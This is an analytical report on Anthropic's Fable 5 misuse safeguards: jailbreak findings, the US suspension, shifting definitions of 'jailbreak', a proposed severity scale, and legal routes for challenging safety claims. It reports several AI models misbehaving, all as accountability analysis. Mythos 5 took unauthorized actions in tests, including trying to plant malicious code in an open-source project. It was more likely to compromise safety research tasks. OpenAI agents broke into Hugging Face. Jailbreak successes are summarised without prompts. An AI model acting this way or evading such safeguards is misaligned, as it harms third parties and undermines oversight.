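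The public competition also produced two jailbreaks that each worked for only one of the simpler tasks. Anthropic reported these jailbreaks in the system card but not in the launch post. A specialist who suspected from the phrase "no universal jailbreaks" that testers had found narrower ones would have been right.

Trajectory Labs got further, persuading the Opus 4.8 stand-in to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, one of the harder tasks. The company had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The method didn't work on other tasks. Two more companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, failed to complete any of their tasks, though 10a Labs spent only about 20 hours on a single one.

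The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable's final safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. These results were interim, and the institute warned against using the times to compare Fable with other models. In its launch post, Anthropic said of these results only that the institute "has made progress towards" a universal jailbreak.

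The system card also contains a prediction that is much easier to test than "robust enough". Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfect, but expects them to withstand several days of nonstop attacks by leading red-teamers. It doesn't say whether any jailbreak would count as a failure or only a reliable universal one. If any jailbreak counts, the prediction was already wrong when Anthropic published it, because the institute had needed only hours to find one. If only a reliable universal jailbreak counts, the safeguards were still holding, though the institute was still working on one.

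This does not show that the safeguards were weak. In Anthropic's own automated test, an AI attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short cyber tasks and Fable 5 to complete only 5%. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi saw progress over earlier systems, which the UK institute had completely broken within hours. He also defended the overcautious classifiers, because without them the public would have got no model of this class. He concluded that someone with enough skill and determination can still get through, but that most attacks are unskilled, so the situation is "probably fine. Probably." I think the evidence supported roughly that conclusion, which is much more modest than "made safe for general use".

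### A jailbreak claim that Anthropic denied

Soon after the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 had been "liberated" and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, that people can do this with nearly all large language models, and that the separate classifiers had stayed active.

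This definition is much narrower than the one in the system card, where Anthropic describes a jailbreak as a deliberate way around the safeguards and includes jailbreaks that work for only one task. Anthropic also counts training the model to refuse among its safeguards. If Pliny got past the model's refusals, one of those safeguards failed, even if the more important one didn't.

Anthropic's factual objections were stronger. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information available in public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content. If all this is right, Pliny's screenshots show very little danger, whatever one calls them. But outsiders couldn't check it, because the only evidence was the screenshots and Anthropic's internal review.

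The security expert Bruce Schneier took Pliny's side on his blog. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) described guardrails meant "to ensure that it can’t be used to create cyberattacks" and wrote that this restriction had been bypassed within days. Anthropic had promised something vaguer than to "ensure" this, but a reader who took the promise as absolute would naturally see a single bypass as breaking it.

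### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and the matter escalated when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The Decoder reported that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, and that the government then had it blocked within hours.

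The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Accounts of what Amazon found differ greatly. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Such a workaround would be close to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said the evidence it had seen amounted to a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass.

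Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the research. She said that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that AI models need to answer them. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she described the result as "the model working as intended" and said that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

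Moussouris's view is the best public evidence about the report, because she had read it and could have disagreed. But Anthropic chose her, and she could assess only what she was given. If five other companies did find something, their findings may not have been in the document she saw. The government didn't publish its evidence, so there is much less public evidence for the claim about "full cyber abilities".

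#### How Anthropic worded its defense

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, but left out the UK institute's progress towards one.

Anthropic also wrote that nobody had told it of a worrying non-universal jailbreak that had produced "a harmful result". It said the jailbreaks people had disclosed to it produced either entirely benign responses or minor findings with "no Mythos-specific uplift". Three days earlier, its system card had included the UK institute's account of a jailbreak that sometimes enabled several steps of malicious work, as well as Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit. The two could be reconciled if Anthropic meant only jailbreaks disclosed after the launch, or only real-world harm, or if it thought no tester had got anything that only a Mythos-class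 model could provide. But a reader who saw only the later statement would conclude that testers had found nothing worse than trivial bugs.

The Norwegian research organization Simula noticed a similar habit elsewhere in the system card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that Anthropic had disclosed several regressions, but quietly, under a reassuring headline. For example, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as an older version to compromise safety research tasks. Simula called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

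Simula's summary doesn't discuss the cyber classifiers, so it only indirectly supports doubts about them. It also criticizes Anthropic for a hidden safeguard that made the model worse at some advanced tasks, but doesn't mention that Anthropic reversed this decision within two days of the launch. Still, its main criticism also applies to the jailbreak results, which Anthropic disclosed in detail in the system card but summarized elsewhere without the worst ones. Simula adds that it found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation, and that Anthropic tells readers more than its competitors do about how its models compare with others.

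### Would the government's standard halt every release?

Anthropic argued that recalling a model over a narrow potential jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer. If that was the standard, Anthropic's argument is clearly right, because the UK institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested and no developer could pass.

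The government never said what its standard was. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, later told a House committee that the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't have to. Without a stated standard, it is hard to say which other models the government's reasoning would cover.

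Barring foreigners does nothing to stop an American criminal with a jailbreak, so the worry was probably that a foreign government or group would get Mythos-level hacking skills through Fable. Fortune (2026) relayed a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the Amazon jailbreak. Semafor said it was unclear what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations.

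A standard that concerned only Mythos-level skills wouldn't halt every release, because it would apply only to models whose unprotected versions are unusually dangerous. An administration official told Axios that they didn't view other models as national security threats. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the general public, and had said in April that it hoped to release such models widely once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". The government could fairly say that it was holding the company to its own description of the danger, and that with hacking skills like these it was safer to act first and investigate afterwards.

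The public evidence doesn't show anyone getting Mythos-level skills, which is a problem for the government's case. Anthropic later reported that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, cutting foreigners off from Fable didn't deprive them of anything the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Anthropic's case has a problem too, because a demonstration on easy vulnerabilities doesn't show the most that a technique can do, and someone would have to try it on hard ones to find out.

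Testers could have measured how much the Amazon technique unlocked in Fable 5 by running it on a set of Firefox vulnerabilities that Anthropic had already used in its own tests. With no safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on that set, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 scored well above 8.8% with the technique, that would mean the technique gave access to skills that Opus 4.8 lacks. A score of 8.8% or lower would support Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor. In its public account, Anthropic describes checking whether other models could match what Fable had done, but not whether the technique could make Fable do more.

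### What Anthropic claimed when Fable came back

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In its post on the redeployment, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail it hadn't given on 12 June. It said every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

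The new classifier's block rate of over 99% covers only the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic maintained that this technique gave access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work". If that is true, the classifier mostly blocks harmless requests, and Anthropic admits that it flags more benign requests during ordinary coding. If the behavior was dangerous, the launch safeguards had failed to stop it. Anthropic says it blocks some harmless requests on purpose, as a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. That is a sensible policy, but it means that a high block rate for this technique isn't evidence that the classifier stops dangerous requests.

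Anthropic also wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", meaning none like those of Mythos 5. The two are the same model, so this is true only while the safeguards work. In the same post, Anthropic said it expected people to find some narrow harmful jailbreaks. Anyone who gets past the classifiers on a hard enough task would have a unique offensive capability, and one such case would make the claim false. A less impressive but accurate claim would have been that Fable 5 gives no unique offensive capabilities to users who don't get past its safeguards.

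#### "Extraordinarily strong"

Anthropic reported that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had examined both the old and the new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement would be important evidence because CAISI is part of the government that had just blocked the model. But the statement is Anthropic's paraphrase, and CAISI's own words don't seem to be public. Readers can't tell how long the researchers tested the safeguards, what access they had, whether they found any jailbreaks, or whether they used the word "extraordinarily".

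Officials' public statements do not assess how hard the safeguards are to break. When he withdrew the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaches people who aren't supposed to have it. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick also spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

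If government testers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, as the paraphrase suggests, it is also unclear why the government blocked a model that had them. Either CAISI examined the safeguards only after the order, or the officials who issued it were applying a different test.

### Three words with changing definitions

Much of the confusion came from Anthropic's own use of the word "jailbreak", which changed several times within three weeks.

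| Where | What counts as a jailbreak | What makes it universal |
|---|---|---|
| System card, 9 June | Any deliberate way around the safeguards, even for one task | It unblocks most or all cyber tasks |
| Launch post, 9 June | Includes minor ones that work only in limited contexts | The user can treat the model as if it had no safeguards |
| Reply to Pliny, June | Only one that bypasses the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with high-risk activities | Not defined |
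| Statement, 12 June | Includes narrow ones | It unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities |
| Redeployment post, 30 June | Minor, narrow harmful or universal | It unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors |

The Amazon finding was a task-specific jailbreak by the system card's definition, and a minor one according to the redeployment post. It probably wasn't a jailbreak by the standard Anthropic applied to Pliny. There's no sign that Anthropic changed its definitions to win the argument, and some of the differences are small. But the company had no fixed definition to cite when critics and officials started using "jailbreak" in their own ways.

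"Harmful" was also ambiguous. Anthropic judged harm by what an attacker gained beyond what other available models offered, so it counted help that those models also give as harmless. The government may have been thinking of what a bypass could lead to next. Pliny's supporters apparently counted any answer the model was supposed to refuse. All three uses are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about the same outputs.

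In a later follow-up post, Anthropic described what the classifiers are supposed to block. It sorts cyber activities into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, so people can now check a reported failure against the list. Exploit development appears under high-risk dual use, which Anthropic expects to block on Fable 5. The Amazon researchers got an exploit demonstration, yet Anthropic had put all the jailbreaks reported so far in its minor category, which it illustrated with requests that are "very unlikely to be harmful".

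The list puts exploits in the high-risk category and makes no exception for easy ones. It does make one for easily found vulnerabilities, since it aims to block only the discovery of those that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic could reply that the exploit was trivial because even its small models could write it. That is a good reason to worry less about the incident, but it doesn't change the exploit's category.

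### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

To avoid a repeat of June, Anthropic has proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level.

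| Axis | Question | What scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or models give the same help |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
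| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

An assessor can raise the resulting level if the rubric seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it, which limits how far a developer can play down a failure. Separating the axes also helps people who disagree about a jailbreak find out whether they disagree about its breadth or about what it adds. In June, Anthropic and its critics were arguing about both at once.

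The scale has a large exception, though. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy and widely known it is. The rule against lowering a score doesn't change this, since there is no higher score to lower. By Anthropic's account of them, both Pliny's jailbreak and the Amazon one would be CJS-0. So the scale wouldn't have settled the dispute unless the government had accepted Anthropic's judgment of the capability gain, which was what they disagreed about.

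That judgment depends on which tools the assessor compares the model with, and these keep improving. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it. This is clearly right for a known flaw, but the same reasoning is more troubling when the existing tools are other AI models with weak safeguards. If several developers failed to block the same dangerous help, each could point to the others and classify its own failure as informational.

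A jailbreak can also score zero because nobody tried it on difficult tasks. Testers who attacked the Opus 4.8 stand-in before the launch couldn't have shown a gain over Opus 4.8, no matter how good their method was. The scale would be more reliable if assessors had to try each technique on tasks that only the strongest models can do.

I think the scale could make claims about safeguards more testable if someone other than the developer did the scoring and the developer said in advance what level of jailbreak it expected to prevent, and for how long. Anthropic hasn't said who will assign the scores. For now it promises only to use the scale in deciding how to respond, and to begin work on mitigations immediately for the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause a devastating impact on power grids or banks, which is a very high threshold.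 The company calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism, so these gaps may not last.

Even a finished scale would measure only how bad a jailbreak is once somebody has it. A company with 50 jailbreaks at CJS-1 and a company with none could both truthfully say they had none above CJS-1. Readers would still need to know how many testers tried and how long it took them.

### Fable 5 after July, and its successor

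After Fable 5 returned, Notebookcheck's *Fable 5 still helps plan cyberattacks after its big comeback, researcher claims* (2026) described a test in which the model helped an independent researcher plan an attack using a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, while rival models reportedly refused. This is one person's claim, and a plan can be anything from a vague outline to usable instructions. But critics can now compare the claim with Anthropic's list, which classes building malware or attack infrastructure as a prohibited use. If the answers helped with either, the classifiers missed something they were intended to block.

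Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In the summary of the new system card, Anthropic says that Fable's additional safeguards "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic still uses the categorical word "prevent", as it did in June, but the phrase "certain tasks" doesn't identify what the safeguards block.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern inside the British government. Part of the reason may be that only selected US organizations can use Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos 5, which the US government had also restricted. The Cabinet Office said the institute continues to collaborate closely with Anthropic, and neither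 side has said whether the institute will get access later.

In August the institute had reported 19 unauthorized actions during cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, so the findings concern what the model does on its own, not how well Fable's classifiers prevent misuse.

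Losing the institute's early tests would matter more for the classifiers. In June the institute found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, although 2,000 submissions to the private bug bounty had found none. The reports mention only Mythos 5.1, so it's unclear from them whether the institute tested the safeguards on Fable 5.1. If it didn't, a statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 would be weaker evidence than the same statement was in June, because the tester most likely to find one hadn't tried.

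## Challenging a claim before watchdogs, regulators and courts

As of mid-November 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a developer described its misuse safeguards truthfully. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 in June, it acted on national security grounds and didn't decide whether Anthropic's claims were accurate. Anyone challenging a claim therefore has to argue from general advertising law, settlements over other products and a few new laws on AI.

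### What US law treats as deceptive

The main US law against misleading advertising is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which makes unfair or deceptive acts unlawful. The FTC enforces it. Under the agency's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

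The rule covers implied claims as well as stated ones. Sometimes the FTC can tell what an advertisement implies from the advertisement alone. Otherwise, FTC policy requires outside evidence, such as a survey of readers, that reasonable consumers read the advertisement as making the implied claim.

The FTC judges a claim by its effect on its intended audience. It also warns that accurate text later on may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A challenger to the phrase "prevent Fable from making any progress" could argue that Anthropic's caption about the lack of evasion attempts came too late to correct it. Anthropic could reply that the caption was right beside the graph, and that developers choosing a model read graphs carefully.

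#### Evidence before publication

A company also needs evidence for an objective claim before publishing it. The FTC calls this evidence a "reasonable basis" and requires it for both express and implied claims. A challenger therefore doesn't have to show that a safeguard failed. If a developer had never measured how many attacks its classifiers stop but claimed 95%, the claim would be deceptive even if the true figure were 96%.

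The amount of evidence needed depends on factors including the type of claim, the cost of getting the evidence, what experts consider reasonable and the consequences if the claim is false. For a claim about biological weapons, those consequences could be catastrophic, so the FTC would have grounds to expect strong evidence. In its *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, the FTC says claims about a product's safety features need competent and reliable scientific evidence. Misuse safeguards look like safety features, but the FTC hasn't said whether it would treat them that way.

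If an advertisement refers to evidence, for example by saying "tests prove", the FTC says the company must have at least as much evidence as the advertisement claims. If the advertisement implies more support than it states, the company needs the amount and type of support implied.

This rule matters for Anthropic's claim about 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, most of which was done on Opus 4.8. A challenger could say that the launch post presented the testing as a test of Fable 5, the product on sale, and that Anthropic didn't have 1,000 hours of such testing. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it disclosed the substitution in the system card and that the safeguards were similar. But it would have to defend its choice of a stand-in, which would be much harder if Opus 4.8 had turned out to be better protected than Fable 5.

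#### Puffery

Advertisers don't need evidence for puffery, which the trade body ANA (2024) describes as obvious hyperbole, exaggerated pride and other claims that nobody can measure. "The world's most exciting AI" would be puffery. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* also counts a statement as puffery if it is so exaggerated that no one is likely to believe it.

Much of the wording in launch posts falls between puffery and an objective claim. "Robust", for example, isn't measurable by itself, but buyers don't treat it as a joke or a boast. ANA notes that the same statement may be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. "Robust" is probably puffery in a slogan, but when it comes just before the results of 1,000 hours of testing, it starts to sound like a summary of those results.

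### Is a vaguer claim safer for the developer?

Suppose one developer claims that its safeguards block at least 95% of a described set of attacks, and a regulator finds that they block 90%. Another developer claims only that its safeguards are "robust", and the regulator finds that they block 60%. The first developer has the bigger legal problem, even though its safeguards are better. Developers can therefore have a legal incentive to word their claims vaguely, at least when they doubt that their safeguards would pass a test.

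The table applies these rules to claims discussed earlier. The middle column gives how an authority would most likely treat each one, but no authority has considered any of these sentences.

| Claim | Likely treatment | What a challenger would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| "robust enough for a general release" (Anthropic) | Close to puffery alone, less so beside test results | What readers took it to mean, and that Anthropic lacked evidence for that |
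| "designed to reduce misuse" (OpenAI) | A statement of purpose | That OpenAI had no such purpose, or that readers took the phrase as a result |
| "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized" (OpenAI) | An opinion | That OpenAI didn't believe it, or lacked the basis that readers would expect |
| "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied to a model" (Anthropic) | Objective, if one test can compare the models | That Anthropic had no fair comparison, or that an earlier model does better |
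| "users cannot cause severe harm" by listed pathways (OpenAI) | Objective | That OpenAI lacked adequate evidence when it published the claim |
| One technique "blocked in over 99% of cases" (Anthropic) | Objective, with an implied reference to tests | That the test was too small or differed from what readers would assume |

Wording a claim as a belief gives a developer some protection, but only a limited amount. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about securities law, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. If a developer wrote "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" after its own testers had told it the opposite, the words "we believe" might not protect it. The case would matter to an AI company that sells shares to the public, but it doesn't govern ordinary advertising.

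Vague wording can also hurt the developer, which can't control how readers interpret it. If enough reasonable customers take "robust" to mean that criminals can't get through, the developer may have to defend that claim, even though it never chose to make it and probably can't support it. A precise claim leaves much less room for misreading. A developer that has run the test it describes and reports the result accurately is safer giving the number than calling its safeguards "robust". Vague wording mainly helps a developer that hasn't run the test or didn't like the result.

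#### Who can bring a challenge

Members of the public can report a claim to the FTC but can't sue under the FTC Act. State attorneys general can sue under their own consumer laws, which are often similar to the Act. Customers can sue under some of these state laws too, but they generally have to show that the claim cost them money, which is a serious obstacle for someone who only thinks a system card is misleading.

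Competitors can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act if a claim has lost them business. They would have the strongest motive to challenge comparisons, such as xAI's statement that Grok 4.6 was the strongest model tested on a biosecurity benchmark. But a rival that sued over the word "robust" would invite the same scrutiny of its own launch posts.

A watchdog group without any of these rights can publicly compare a developer's documents and ask an authority to act. Its best evidence will usually be two statements by the developer that contradict each other.

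### Four settlements about technology that didn't perform as claimed

The FTC has acted against companies it accused of exaggerating what their security products or AI could do. The four cases below all ended in settlements, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right, and each order binds only the company that settled. The cases still show what kind of claim the agency will act against.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Resemblance to a safeguard claim |
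|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv (2024) | Its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | They missed weapons and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles | Close, because a classifier also misses some threats and blocks some harmless requests |
| IntelliVision (2024) | A photo or video couldn't fool its facial recognition software | The company lacked adequate evidence | Very close, because the claim concerned people trying to defeat the system |
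| Workado (2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | An independent test found 53% on general text | Close to a block rate that a developer applies beyond its test set |
| Zoom (2020) | Its meetings had end-to-end encryption | Zoom kept keys that could give it access to meetings | Weaker, because "end-to-end encryption" has a settled technical meaning |

Evolv sold its scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. School officials then made the system more sensitive, and the reported false alarm rate was 50%, although Evolv had promised to avoid nuisance alarms. When Evolv later introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, it acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some. AI developers face the same tradeoff when they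 tighten their classifiers, and a claim that mentions only the attacks they catch leaves out the false alarms.

In its complaint, the FTC also objected to the product's name. The digital rights group EFF quotes the FTC as calling the difference between "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction". The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its accuracy, its test results and any other material aspect of performance, and lets certain schools cancel their contracts.

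All five commissioners approved the case. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) described its first count as one about "false and unsubstantiated claims about the effectiveness" of the scanners. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has therefore already supported a case of this type.

IntelliVision's claim is the closest to one about jailbreaks, since both say that a system will withstand deliberate deception. A developer that called its model "robust to jailbreaks" without testing it against capable attackers would be in much the same position. It is also risky to advertise a figure without stating its scope, as Workado did. The company advertised 98% accuracy for a detector that, according to the FTC, had been trained mainly on academic writing. Anthropic was more careful with its 99% figure, because it specified the one technique that the figure covered.

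Engineers agree that a system isn't end-to-end encrypted if the provider holds the keys, which made the FTC's case against Zoom simpler. A claim about universal jailbreaks would be harder to challenge because the term has no agreed definition. A developer could defend a claim that sounds false by pointing to its own definition, although the FTC would still ask what customers understood.

The four cases differ from misuse claims in who relies on the product. A school bought Evolv's scanners to find weapons, so a false claim about detection affected the purchase. Someone who buys access to Fable 5 to write software may not care much whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, and may even prefer weaker safeguards that block fewer requests. A developer could therefore argue that its safeguard claim wasn't material to its customers. The FTC has a good reply, since it normally presumes that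 express claims are material and gives special weight to claims about safety. Consumer law still fits this problem awkwardly, because the people most at risk from misuse may never use the model.

### Rules written for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids that difficulty because it doesn't depend on customers. It requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

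SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer honestly predicted that no public jailbreak would appear for six months, and had good tests behind the prediction, it wouldn't break the law if one appeared after two months. A sincere prediction based on almost no testing might not qualify, because it might not be reasonable. The exception makes SB 53 more lenient than the FTC Act, under which good faith is generally no defense.

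The exception applies to statements, not to the separate duty to follow the framework. A company that skipped a safeguard its framework requires could therefore be liable for skipping it, even if it sincerely believed and said that it had complied. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves a gap for some claims about cyber safeguards. It covers a single incident that harms more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident can involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but for cyberattacks the model must be acting without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs each step and the model only helps, a false claim about safeguards against such an attack may not count as a false claim about catastrophic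 risk. A large developer could still be liable if it misrepresented its compliance with a framework that covers these attacks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 bars large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in their required safety documents. "Knowingly" makes a violation hard to prove, because a developer that misled readers through carelessness would not have broken the rule. Lawmakers later agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, so a challenger would need to rely on the amended text.

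The European Union relies more on making developers justify their claims than on banning false statements. Under its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories that develop the most powerful models must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable. The explanation must include their safety margins and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's promise in its Frontier Governance Framework to document such conditions closely follows this wording. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Act requires all developers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act also allows fines for giving the European Commission misleading information in response to a formal request.

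Under the European system, developers give the AI Office their full justification, but the public may see only a summary. If a system card uses the phrase "sufficiently minimized" without defining it, the developer may or may not have given the AI Office a definite threshold.

### The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 concerned what a developer's framework required. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. In the launch post, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was deploying its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date". In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said this was the first model it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards".

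Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not activated all the safeguards its framework calls for at this level. According to Nolan, these include special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before release. The allegation concerns the model's own misbehavior, so it doesn't bear on whether OpenAI's protections against human misuse worked. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page lists some of those protections, including refusal training and classifiers that send high-risk requests to a weaker model.

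OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the system card that the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed with the result. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

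Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

The last point is the hardest for OpenAI to answer. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI instead interpreted the old version in the document that announced the model, which made it hard to tell whether the interpretation came before the decision to release. OpenAI has a better case on autonomy. It admits that it has no definitive test, but no company could prove that a model completely lacks an ability.

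OpenAI also benefited from writing an unclear rule. If a framework has two plausible meanings, a company can choose the one that is easier to meet and say that its claim of compliance was reasonable and made in good faith. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company has to follow a plan it wrote itself. Even that requirement becomes hard to enforce if the plan is vague enough.

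The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling on the allegation seems to have followed.

The same groups used OpenAI's framework to criticize it again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved "looks awfully like" it met the framework's Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and Johnston said a plain reading would support that. This challenge was easier to state than February's because the critics could compare the criteria with a known attack.

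### The FTC's inquiry and the state lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Keith (2026) reported that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violation (*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

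In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* relays a report that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is interested in more than the incidents. With both kinds of documents, it can compare what the companies told the public with what they knew at the time, which outsiders can't do.

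State attorneys general have gone further and sued, though mostly over other kinds of claim. In June, Florida accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its safety efforts. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the state's allegation that the company promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI but provided only 1% to 2%. If the state can prove the lower figure, it won't need to argue about what a reasonable person would have understood, but few safeguard claims would allow such an easy comparison.

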